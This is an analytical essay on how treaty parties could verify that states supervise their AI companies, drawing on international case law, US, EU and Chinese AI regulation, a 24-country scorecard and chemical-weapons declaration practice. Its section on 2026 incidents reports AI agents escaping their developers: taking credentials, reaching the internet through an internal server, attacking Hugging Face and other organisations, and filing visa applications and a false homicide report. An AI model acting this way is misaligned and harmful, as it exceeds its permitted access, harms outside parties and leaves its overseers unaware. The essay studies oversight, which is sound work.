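# How treaty parties could verify that states supervise their own AI companies

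## Treaties bind states, but companies train the models

An international treaty on artificial intelligence would consist of promises between governments. Those promises might limit how anyone trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, or set safety tests that the models must pass. Companies do not sign treaties, but private companies do most of the work of building these models, as Trager, Harack and colleagues noted in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023).

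A treaty therefore reaches a company only through the state where the company operates. That state has to license the company, inspect it, order changes and punish breaches. These tasks are called supervision, and the domestic body that carries them out is the national regulator. The other treaty parties depend largely on the company's own government for information about it, and that government may be weak, biased or misinformed. States have faced this problem before with chemical plants, exporters of sensitive goods, banks, firms that pay bribes, and airlines.

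International inspectors could in principle deal with the companies directly. Trager and colleagues, who propose an international body to certify each state's supervision, would still leave the companies to domestic regulators. This is reasonable because countries with leading AI companies worry that outside monitors would spread their technology, and a local regulator can respond faster to a violation. But it also means that most of the evidence passes through a government with an interest in what that evidence shows.

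Much of the writing on AI verification assumes a simpler situation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules. They imagine the United States and China checking on each other, with each state closely involved in AI development and trying to cheat. They add that many of their tools would also work on companies, but they leave domestic regulation to future research. When companies train the models, a government or a company could cheat, separately or together.

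### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose state A promises state B that no company in A will train a model with more than an agreed amount of compute without a licence and safety checks. Compute is the computing power used in training, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A year later, B wants to know whether A is keeping its promise.

B's lawyers can start with A's statute. They can check that the limit matches the treaty, look for exemptions, and see whether the penalties would deter a very rich company. This evidence of law can show that A's supervision is inadequate, since an exemption for "research" might undo the whole rule. But B learns only what A's regulator is allowed to do, so it can't conclude from the statute that A supervises its companies adequately.

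Next, A shows B an inspectorate with a hundred staff, a budget, and the power to enter data centres and demand training records. This evidence of capacity is harder to produce than a statute because A has to pay for the inspectorate every year. B now knows that A could supervise its companies, but not whether the staff carry out any inspections.

So B asks for A's record of inspections, orders and fines, but that record is hard to interpret. Suppose A's inspectors report a year with no violations, and B had thought them equally likely to be diligent or lax. B expects diligent inspectors to report a clean year 80 per cent of the time, since they would occasionally catch a violation, and lax ones to do so 95 per cent of the time. The clean year should then lower B's confidence that the inspectors are diligent from 50 per cent to about 46. These numbers are invented, and the result reverses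 if diligent inspectors deter violations so well that they report clean years more often than lax ones do. B cannot tell from the count alone which is the case. A long list of fines is also ambiguous, because it might reflect vigilant inspectors or companies that treat fines as a running cost.

B wants evidence that supervision changes how companies behave. Observed conduct is the closest thing to such evidence, but it needs a comparison. From abroad, a company that stays under the limit because it ran out of chips looks just like one that stays under it because an inspector would have stopped it. B learns almost nothing about the regulator if no firm ever wanted to cross the limit. It learns much more when a company visibly does something it did not want to do, such as delaying an announced training run and changing the model after the regulator withholds the licence over a failed safety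 test.

### Cannot, will not, or does not know

The value of each kind of evidence depends on which failure B fears. A's supervision could fail because A is unable to supervise its companies, is unwilling to, or is being deceived by them.

Inability is the easiest of these to detect. Engineers who can read a training log are scarce, and companies pay them more than a ministry can. B can check A's capacity by looking at staffing and budgets, or by asking A's inspectors to work through a sample case. A may even admit the weakness if doing so brings help. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed international body could monitor firms directly, as a service to states that want it. But their proposal would also cut uncertified states off from AI markets, which would give a struggling government a reason to hide that it needs help.

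A government may be able to supervise its AI companies but unwilling to, and AI gives it strong motives for being unwilling. A leading AI company brings in investment and tax, and its models may matter to the armed forces. A government may also feel that it gives away an advantage if it restricts its own company while rivals abroad continue. Capacity is almost worthless as evidence of willingness, because an inspectorate quietly told to be lenient has the same payroll as a strict one. Fines on small firms also prove little. B should look for decisions that went against A's interests, such as refusing a licence to its leading AI company. B should also seek some evidence that A did not compile, since A controls its own files.

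A government may also supervise honestly and still be deceived. A company might spread one large training run over many sites and report each part as a small job; Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. A's records would then be wrong even if its law is sound, its inspectors are competent and it reports honestly. Sharing those records with B cannot correct the error, because A was deceived before it wrote them. Evidence that does not depend on the company's paperwork can help. Inspectors can count chips in person, or re-run part of a declared workload to see whether it gives the declared result. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective across a wide range of claims. In this case A and B both want to know what the company is doing, so A might welcome B's information.

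These failures overlap. A government that would prefer not to know what its companies are doing makes itself easy to deceive, and B may never establish which failure occurred.

### What the law asks of a supervising state

If one of A's companies trains an unlicensed model, A may have broken the treaty, depending on whether it took on a duty of result or a duty of conduct. Under a duty of result, A is in breach on the day the training run crosses the limit, however hard its inspectors tried. Under a duty of conduct, which lawyers also call due diligence, A is in breach if it failed to make a proper effort, and the company's act alone does not prove that.

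The International Court of Justice (2010) had to choose between these readings in a dispute over a paper-pulp mill. The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay, and a 1975 treaty obliges both to protect it. In 2005 Uruguay authorised the company Botnia to build a mill on the river's bank. Argentina sued, arguing that the duty to prevent pollution was one of result. The Court held that a duty to adopt and enforce rules is a duty of conduct, but that adopting rules is not enough to fulfil it. The state must also enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance" and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring them.

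Argentina then had to prove that Uruguay had failed to meet its obligations, but could not. The Court kept the burden of proof on the party making the claim, though it expected the other side to co-operate in providing evidence. On 9 January 2008 the mill's discharge of chlorinated organic compounds had reached 13 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 6. Uruguay's permit allowed yearly averaging, and the judges wanted convincing evidence of "a more enduring problem" before they would find a breach. Argentina also reported traces of nonylphenols, chemicals found in some detergents, with the highest concentrations near and downstream of the mill. Uruguay relied partly on sworn statements from officials at Botnia, the company it was supposed to supervise, that the mill had never used them. Nothing suggests that the officials lied, and the Court found no clear evidence linking the chemicals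 to the mill.

Argentina complained that Uruguay had far better access to the facts. The Court rejected this argument because Argentina could see Uruguay's data and had gathered plenty of its own, including water samples that an Argentine scientific team took at ten sites along its side of the river. B would find it harder to gather evidence at home, because river pollution crosses the border but a training run in a data centre leaves little that B could collect. Tolerating an isolated lapse would also be riskier under an AI treaty. One bad day's effluent barely changes a yearly average, but one unlicensed training run may produce exactly the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. If the drafters of an AI treaty want A to carry the burden of showing that it supervises properly, they should probably write that into the text, because the Court refused to read such a rule into a treaty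 that did not contain one.

A year later, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained the duty more fully in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). "The Area" is the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, where a company may mine only if a state sponsors it. Two small Pacific states, Nauru and Tonga, were sponsoring Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (American Society of International Law [ASIL], 2011). Nauru asked for an opinion on a sponsor's obligations. The Law of the Sea Convention gives sponsors a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow the rules, and an AI treaty might well use the verb "ensure" too.

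The Chamber read "ensure" as a duty "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", not as a guarantee of compliance. It saw this as a middle course, because it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private firm and unsatisfactory to let the state disclaim all responsibility for private conduct. To meet the duty, a state has to adopt laws and take administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance, keep them under review, and make the contractor's obligations enforceable. The Chamber added that these measures may include mechanisms for active supervision.

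A private contract between the state and the company is not an adequate substitute. One of the Chamber's reasons was that outsiders would find it difficult to verify, from public measures, that the state had met its obligations. B would have the same difficulty if a government relied on confidential safety agreements with its AI companies.

The Chamber was just as careful about when a sponsor escapes liability. The sponsor answers for its own failure and never simply for the contractor's. Whoever claims compensation must show that the state fell short, that damage occurred, and that the shortfall caused the damage; nobody may presume the causal link. The possible outcomes under the duty to ensure look like this:

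| | The contractor's breach causes damage | No damage occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The state supervised diligently | The contractor is liable. The state is not, even if the contractor cannot pay in full. | The state owes nothing. |
| The state failed to supervise diligently | The state is liable if its failure caused the damage. | The Convention imposes no liability, but general international law still governs the state's breach. |

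In the top left cell, damage can go uncompensated because the state was diligent and the contractor is bankrupt. ITLOS could only suggest a trust fund to cover such damage. The bottom right cell may matter more for AI, because a government could neglect its supervision for years, and be in breach throughout, before any company took advantage.

Some duties fall outside this scheme. ITLOS listed "direct obligations" that a sponsor owes in its own right, such as assisting the international authority that oversees seabed mining. A state that neglects these cannot defend itself by saying it took appropriate measures to control its contractor. Similarly, Uruguay won on pollution but lost on its procedural duties to inform, notify and negotiate with Argentina. It is much easier to determine whether a government sent a notice on time than whether it was vigilant, so an AI treaty could make A directly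 responsible for reporting training runs or admitting visitors.

The due diligence standard also becomes stricter as the risk grows. ITLOS said it should be more severe for riskier activities and would change with scientific knowledge. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice tied the required conduct to the probability and seriousness of the harm. It expected states to have an enforcement mechanism and to exercise "adequate vigilance to make such a system function effectively". All of these rulings concern the environment, and no court has applied them to an AI treaty. But if frontier models pose anything like the risks that would lead states to sign one, a court following this reasoning would hold A's regulator to a high standard.

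Under this standard, B has to assess A's supervision as well as the companies' conduct, because a determined firm can evade good inspectors and an unsupervised one may still go a year without an unlicensed training run. B needs to know whether the inspectors went to the companies that mattered, what they looked at there, and what happened when a company refused an order. "Reasonably appropriate" sets no numerical threshold for any of this, and ITLOS left the choice of measures largely to each state, within the bounds of good faith and reason. A could satisfy a court with sound laws, competent staff and steady enforcement while its companies went on much as before. B signed the treaty to change what those companies do, so it has reason to ask for evidence of that change even where the law does not require A to achieve it.

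## What outsiders can see of AI supervision in the United States, the European Union and China

No treaty yet limits how companies train frontier models, so no government has had to prove to others that it supervises its AI companies. An official in B's foreign ministry could still rehearse verification by examining what the public record, as of early December 2026, shows about supervision in the United States, the European Union and China.

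The United States, the European Union and China supervise different things. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government deals with them through voluntary arrangements and, occasionally, its security powers. The EU regulates models placed on its market, many of them from companies based elsewhere. China has strong AI companies of its own and requires them to file with a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public.

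### The United States: voluntary promises and one forced withdrawal

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets companies give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, with a 30-day review window. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). B's official would report that Washington can't keep a frontier model off the market if she read only the order.

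Her report would soon have been wrong. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treated the result as licensing in practice. Anthropic would hardly have taken its best products off the market for nearly three weeks by choice, so B has some real evidence of effect. B also has a reason to be careful with evidence of law, because the June order provided for less supervision on paper than the government exercised, whereas statutes often provide for more.

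B does not know the rule behind the decision. The Information (2026) reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Without that information, B cannot tell whether the two models failed a test, what Anthropic changed before 1 July, or whether another company's model would have been treated the same way. Anthropic warned in its October filing for a stock-market listing that government bodies might target it "disproportionately or selectively", including through licensing restrictions (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). However, Lawfare noted that OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. B can conclude that the US government is able to stop a leading company and has been willing to do so, but one decision with no published reasons is little evidence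 of whether it would do so each time a treaty required it.

The next public step was much less demanding for the companies. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. The one-page accord names no consequence for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Trump called it "morally binding". It says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but Duball, in *White House,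 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

The important detail for B is that, under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The US government might therefore know no more about the findings than B does. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International. That change would matter to other treaty parties, because the agency would have audits to check and could later show them to B. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing laws would punish careless companies anyway. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, which is a problem for B too.

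A task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force is responsible for the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. It first met officially on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, and Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches and hacks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) relays a White House account that the members did not discuss any new laws or rules. This is thin evidence of capacity, because B can see who is in charge and what their deadline is but can't see any inspectors.

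On 3 December the six companies met the task force and accepted dates for their commitments. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. The dates come from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

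Oddly, each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would check. Those standards are the company's own. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House as writing of "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Six companies could therefore meet the January deadline with six different standards, some very easy to pass. B could check the roadmaps, which the companies have to announce, but it will learn about the rest only if somebody chooses to publish it.

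### California's statute

The most developed American law on frontier models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which passed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer that breaks the law, including by departing from its own framework, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

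California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get powers to verify what the companies claim (Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Disclosure is easier to set up than verification. In a November report on the law's first year, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote that California still needed to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations that can test a company's claims, and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The state was also still deciding which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

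These are fairly basic questions for a law that passed more than a year ago. But Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, and in that respect it may help outsiders more than the federal arrangements do. If a company promises in its published framework to run a certain test before release, and its release documents don't mention the test, B can notice that from abroad. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, and in September 2026 California became the first to pass a law on audit standards, which the White House accord lacks.

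B would still be unwise to base a treaty on California's rules. The United States would be the treaty party, and the federal government would answer for a breach. Federal policy on AI "changed twice in fifteen months", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the federal government now contests the states' own rules through an executive order. It may therefore try to remove the part of American supervision that B can see most easily.

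### The European Union: strong powers that nobody has finished using

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fine applies if a company answers a request with incorrect or misleading information, which matters if B worries that companies are deceiving an honest regulator.

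The EU offers the strongest evidence of law of the three, but that law can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records that in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, but B would have to keep checking for changes.

The capacity of the Commission's AI Office, which does the supervising, is harder to judge. When the Commission set up the office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. That total includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and the office also promotes the use of AI. B would want to know how many of the staff can read a training log or run a dangerous-capability test, and it can't learn that from the total.

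The Commission has started to use its powers. In October Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' agents hacked other organisations. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the office had first read what the companies disclosed voluntarily and judged it insufficient. This is modest evidence that the supervision is genuine, because a regulator that only wanted to appear active could have accepted the voluntary disclosures.

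As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it could open formal investigations as early as that month. So B can see that the Commission is active, but so far can see no effect on the companies beyond having to reply.

The investigations may also fail on a point of law. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disagreement among lawyers about whether the Act covers these incidents. Those who think it doesn't rely on Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. The agents that escaped were in training or under test. However, Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and one could argue that an agent attacking a real company is in such conditions. The reply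 would be that the drafters were thinking of planned trials with users, and nobody planned these attacks. Both readings seem arguable, and the Commission will probably have to pick one and defend it in court.

That dispute matters more to a treaty party than to the two companies. If the exemption covers everything before release, European supervision mostly begins once the model is finished, and a treaty that limits training needs a regulator that can act earlier. The Act does give the Commission one early notice. A provider must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed 10^25 computing operations in training, the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk". But that notice isn't much use if the law stops the Commission from asking what happens during the training run.

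The EU asks American companies questions under its own law, so their answers don't pass through the American government. A European official who doubted a US declaration could compare it with what the company told the AI Office. Another treaty party might want to copy this arrangement, but few other states have a market large enough to make a company reply.

### China: a filing system built around public release

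China has written targeted rules instead of one general AI law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists rules on generative AI services (2023), the labelling of generated content (2025), chatbots that imitate human companions (spring 2026) and the responsible use of agents (spring 2026). The most relevant here is the 2023 rule, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It requires companies that offer a service able to influence public opinion, which includes any general chatbot, to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

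*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, gives an idea of what the assessment involves. It tells the company to ask its model at least 1,000 sampled questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them. The company also has to sample its training data, and must not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the sample from it is illegal or harmful. Many of the risks on the committee's list concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of rights. The list only partly covers B's worries about a frontier model, for instance that it could evade its developer's control or help someone attack a power grid.

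China's system covers training only for companies preparing a public release, and it examines the data, not the amount of compute. The Interim Measures expressly do not apply to an organisation that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could train a model far above any treaty limit and use it for its own research without filing anything with the regulator. The European exemption for research leaves a similar gap. Although the two legal systems have very little in common, both put their main checkpoint at public release. That is natural for product rules but makes them an awkward fit for a treaty about training.

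The public evidence of supervision in China mostly shows successes. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of services that have completed their filing, but, like the clean inspection year in the earlier example, such a list could come from a strict regulator or a lenient one. B would learn more from the number of refusals than from the number of approvals, but the lists include only approvals. B would need to know how many companies applied, how many applications officials refused or sent back for changes, and why.

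Still, B could check one kind of effect from its own embassy. Chinese services have to label what their AI generates, so an official can open the apps, ask for some pictures and articles, and count the labels. The test is cheap and requires no Chinese co-operation. If the labels are there, the regulator has changed what companies do on at least one matter. But labelling costs companies little, so this is weak evidence that the same regulator would make a leading company abandon a training run.

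### Who found out first when agents escaped

Laws and task forces are hard to compare across three such different systems. The incidents of 2026 are more useful because they confronted supervisors with real, unplanned events. In these incidents, several AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) acted outside the companies that were training or testing them.

The best-known incident began inside OpenAI. On 26 May, while the company was training an unreleased model, some of its agents found a way to reach the internet indirectly through an internal server for software packages. On 4 July, after their activity had overloaded the server, OpenAI revoked the credentials they had taken. That month OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel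 some credentials and learned that the platform had already done so because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached other services too (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*).

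Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it before OpenAI knew who the attacker was. In this episode, that is the biggest problem for any supervision scheme that relies on declarations. If OpenAI had filed an honest return with a regulator after the attack but before it contacted Hugging Face, the return would have omitted the attack because OpenAI did not know about it, not because it was hiding it.

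Anthropic's incidents came to light differently. One of its models gained access without permission to three outside organisations. Another, under test, filled in a public form on the US State Department's website and submitted one visa application in May and 19 more in August. The department learned what the applications were when Anthropic told it on 8 October, about five months after the first. An official there said that the department had processed none of them and that its systems were not compromised, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Tests also produced an invented report of a homicide, which went to the authorities in Philadelphia, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026).

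The US government reacted quickly once it knew. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report and fix such incidents, in a statement to Axios published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But, as Aydogan noted, it specified no penalty or means of enforcement. This was the task force's first action, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies. Six days later, the task force's leaders held the meeting at which nobody discussed new rules.

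The European response was slower but had a stronger legal basis. The AI Office wrote to both companies, found their voluntary disclosures inadequate, and asked for more. Its officials also relied on what the companies had already chosen to reveal. The incidents are hardly a test of China's regulators, since both companies are American. If Chinese companies disclosed nothing similar, B could not tell whether no agents had escaped or nobody had reported the escapes. Under the Interim Measures, an accident with a model that the public can't use would fall outside the filing system, though other Chinese laws on cybersecurity might apply.

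Regulators didn't discover any of the incidents whose sequence of events is known. A victim noticed one and a company reported another. This suggests that American companies are at least sometimes willing to report embarrassing incidents, and B should give them some credit for that, but it gives B little reason to credit the supervisors. Anthropic's disclosure promptly drew a public warning from the White House and questions from Brussels, and a company that saw this might look less hard for its own incidents. A legal duty to report helps only if staying silent is riskier than disclosing, and a duty without a penalty doesn't ensure that.

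Anthropic revised the way it evaluates models, according to EconoTimes. B can't tell whether supervision caused the change, because the embarrassment of the incidents also gave the company a reason to make it. The speed of incident reporting will be a better test. Before October, the US government waited months to hear about the visa applications. If companies report the next incidents within days, B will have a before-and-after comparison of something the task force explicitly demanded. The comparison will include only incidents that somebody notices.

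### A scorecard of 24 countries

Instead of reading all this material itself, B might consult someone else's comparison. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, published one in November 2026. It assesses 24 countries, including the United States, China, France, Germany and Italy, on 22 indicators. Each country gets one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. The World Internet Conference gives no overall scores and says not to read the results as a ranking.

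The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 specific facts, answered yes or no to each, and derived the tiers from combinations of the answers. A country in tier S or A has what they call "relatively stable arrangements". What it takes to get there varies a good deal between indicators:

| Indicator | Minimum for tier A | Share of countries in S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | National AI standards, a seat on the international standards committee, and one supporting arrangement such as a testing scheme | About two-thirds |
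| Laws, policies and ethical rules | One set of binding or adopted AI rules, plus one penalty, investigation or regulatory meeting about a specific product | More than half |
| Independent verification | An official assessment or certification scheme, plus continuing supervision or published findings | More than 40 per cent |
| Incident reporting | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a record of handling an actual incident | About a quarter |
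| Control of deployment | Rules on approval or risk reduction, a way to suspend or withdraw systems, and an actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction | About a fifth |

Broadly, a smaller share of these countries meets the criteria that require more than written documents. Most can write a standard, but only around five have a system for controlling deployment and can show that they used it. The researchers don't accept the adoption of a rule as proof that anyone carried it out, so they look for records of enforcement, exercises and responses since January 2024.

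In the terms of the earlier example, the scorecard covers law, capacity and activity but barely measures effect. Only a handful of its 130 facts come close, such as whether an authority has suspended a system and whether officials verified that someone corrected a fault after an incident. None compares what companies did before and after a rule, so a regulator could earn a high tier for a busy year in which no company changed what it did.

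The threshold for laws is low. State rules count towards a country's tier, and so does a single regulatory meeting about one product. On those criteria, the United States could reach tier A with SB 53 and one such meeting, without any federal statute on AI. The incident of 12 June might also count, since the researchers accept decisions about specific products. They would count it the same way whether or not the government had published a reason for it. The EU is not one of the 24, so its regulations count three times, for France, Germany and Italy, and the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, has no entry.

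B should also consider who did the grading. The writing group came from the conference, Renmin University, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Beijing institute for AI safety, though one of the three co-leads works at Cambridge. The contributors include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax, all of which Chinese regulators supervise. None of this shows that the grades are biased. The published criteria let B repeat the grading for any country, and a state negotiating with China would probably want to do so.

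Repeating the scorecard would not fix a deeper limitation, which is its reliance on public records. The researchers mark a fact as absent when they can't find it in their sources, though they acknowledge that it may exist. A government that inspects rigorously but publishes nothing therefore gets a lower tier than one that inspects lightly and issues press releases. The American testing framework would not count while it stays secret, even if it is excellent. The scorecard was also out of date when it appeared, because its cut-off of 31 August 2026 leaves out the accord, the reporting mandate and the AI Office's requests for information.

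## Chemical industry declarations and the comparison of trade records

The World Internet Conference's researchers could count only what governments had made public. Treaty drafters can get more information by requiring each party to report on its industry to a common body. The Chemical Weapons Convention has required such reports since 1997. Its 193 parties report on thousands of chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, where a permanent staff called the Technical Secretariat checks the reports.

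The Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses in plastics, pesticides or ink, so it also had to cover private companies. Article VI obliges each party to adopt "the necessary measures to ensure" that anyone under its jurisdiction makes, keeps, trades and uses toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. The seabed judges, interpreting a different treaty, read "ensure" as a duty to do the utmost, but not to guarantee the result.

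Article VII requires each state party to forbid people and companies to do what the Convention forbids states to do, back the ban with criminal penalties, and extend it to its own nationals abroad. Each party must also name a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and the other parties, and tell the OPCW which laws it has passed.

### Which plants have to report

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much industry needs them. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of other carbon-based chemicals. The thresholds below come from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), and the facility counts for the end of 2024 come from the OPCW's annual report (2025).

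| Class | Typical contents | When a plant site has to report | Declarable facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents, mustard gas and their closest precursors | Separate, stricter rules; the state must license production | 28 |
| Schedule 2 | Less common toxic chemicals and precursors, such as arsenic trichloride | Above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 457 |
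| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene and triethanolamine | Above 30 tonnes a year | 400 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Carbon-based chemicals on none of the schedules | Above 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,617 |

About 84 per cent of the facilities are in the last class. A facility can be in this class without making any scheduled chemicals, but some have equipment and staff that could switch to making more dangerous chemicals. An AI treaty would follow the same logic if it required data centres to report based on how many chips they hold, regardless of what they run on them.

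Some chemical plants must report their production but are not open to OPCW inspection. A Schedule 3 site must report if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical, but inspectors may visit only if it makes more than 200 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). This gap affects few facilities, since 5,072 of the 5,502 declarable facilities were open to inspection.

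### How a figure travels from a company to The Hague

The OPCW's guidelines cover how states report their data and leave each state to decide how to collect it. Other states therefore cannot tell from a state's declaration whether it sent every company a legal demand or copied some figures from its customs office.

The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) describe how Britain uses legal notices to collect trade data from companies. If a British trader exports 40 tonnes of triethanolamine to Brazil, the National Authority serves the trader with a notice under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The trader must fill in an electronic form with the chemical's name and registry number, the quantity and the destination, and someone with legal authority to act for the company must sign it. Failing to return the form without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and so is knowingly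 giving false information. The duty applies to any quantity, because many small exports might add up to a declarable total.

The trader must also name the British companies that supplied the chemical and those that bought it. If one of them hasn't sent in a form, the National Authority knows which company to contact. This cross-check within a single country is a good way to catch companies that don't declare, but it won't catch two companies that agree to leave each other off their forms.

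The National Authority then adds up the figures on the forms and sends the national total to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The total shows how much triethanolamine Britain exported to Brazil but not which companies exported it or in how many shipments. Brazil's National Authority does the same for imports, using what its own companies reported.

The declaration lists each plant above the thresholds by name and location. But states report a Schedule 3 plant's output only as a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, so the Secretariat can't check the national total precisely by adding up the plants. For Schedules 2 and 3, states also declare planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins, and any additional activity at least five days before it starts.

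At every stage before the figures reach the OPCW in The Hague, they depend on the companies or on the government that supervises those companies. The OPCW can check the figures in two ways, by visiting plants and by comparing what two governments declared about the same trade.

### What the OPCW's count of national laws leaves out

Every year the OPCW also reports on how well the parties have carried out Article VII. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the position at 31 July 2025. Of the 193 parties, 192 had a National Authority; the exception was Somalia. Some 166 had reported passing at least some of the necessary law, and 130 had law covering all seven of the "initial measures". These are the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable plants:

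- definitions of the Convention's main terms
- controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, including reports on imports and exports
- prohibitions on what the Convention bans
- penalties for breaking the law
- criminal law that also applies to nationals abroad
- a legal basis for detailed regulations
- a National Authority

A state can satisfy all seven criteria without inspecting a plant or prosecuting anyone. Six are about what the law provides. The seventh requires an office to exist, and one with a single part-time official is enough. The OPCW reports that 150 states have full criminal penalties for breaking the basic ban on chemical weapons, but the criteria don't cover whether any of those states has charged anyone.

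States with declarable plants need further laws, such as laws to license Schedule 1 production and admit OPCW inspectors. At least one such measure was in force in 126 states, including some that had reported no declarable plants, but this is again evidence only that the laws exist.

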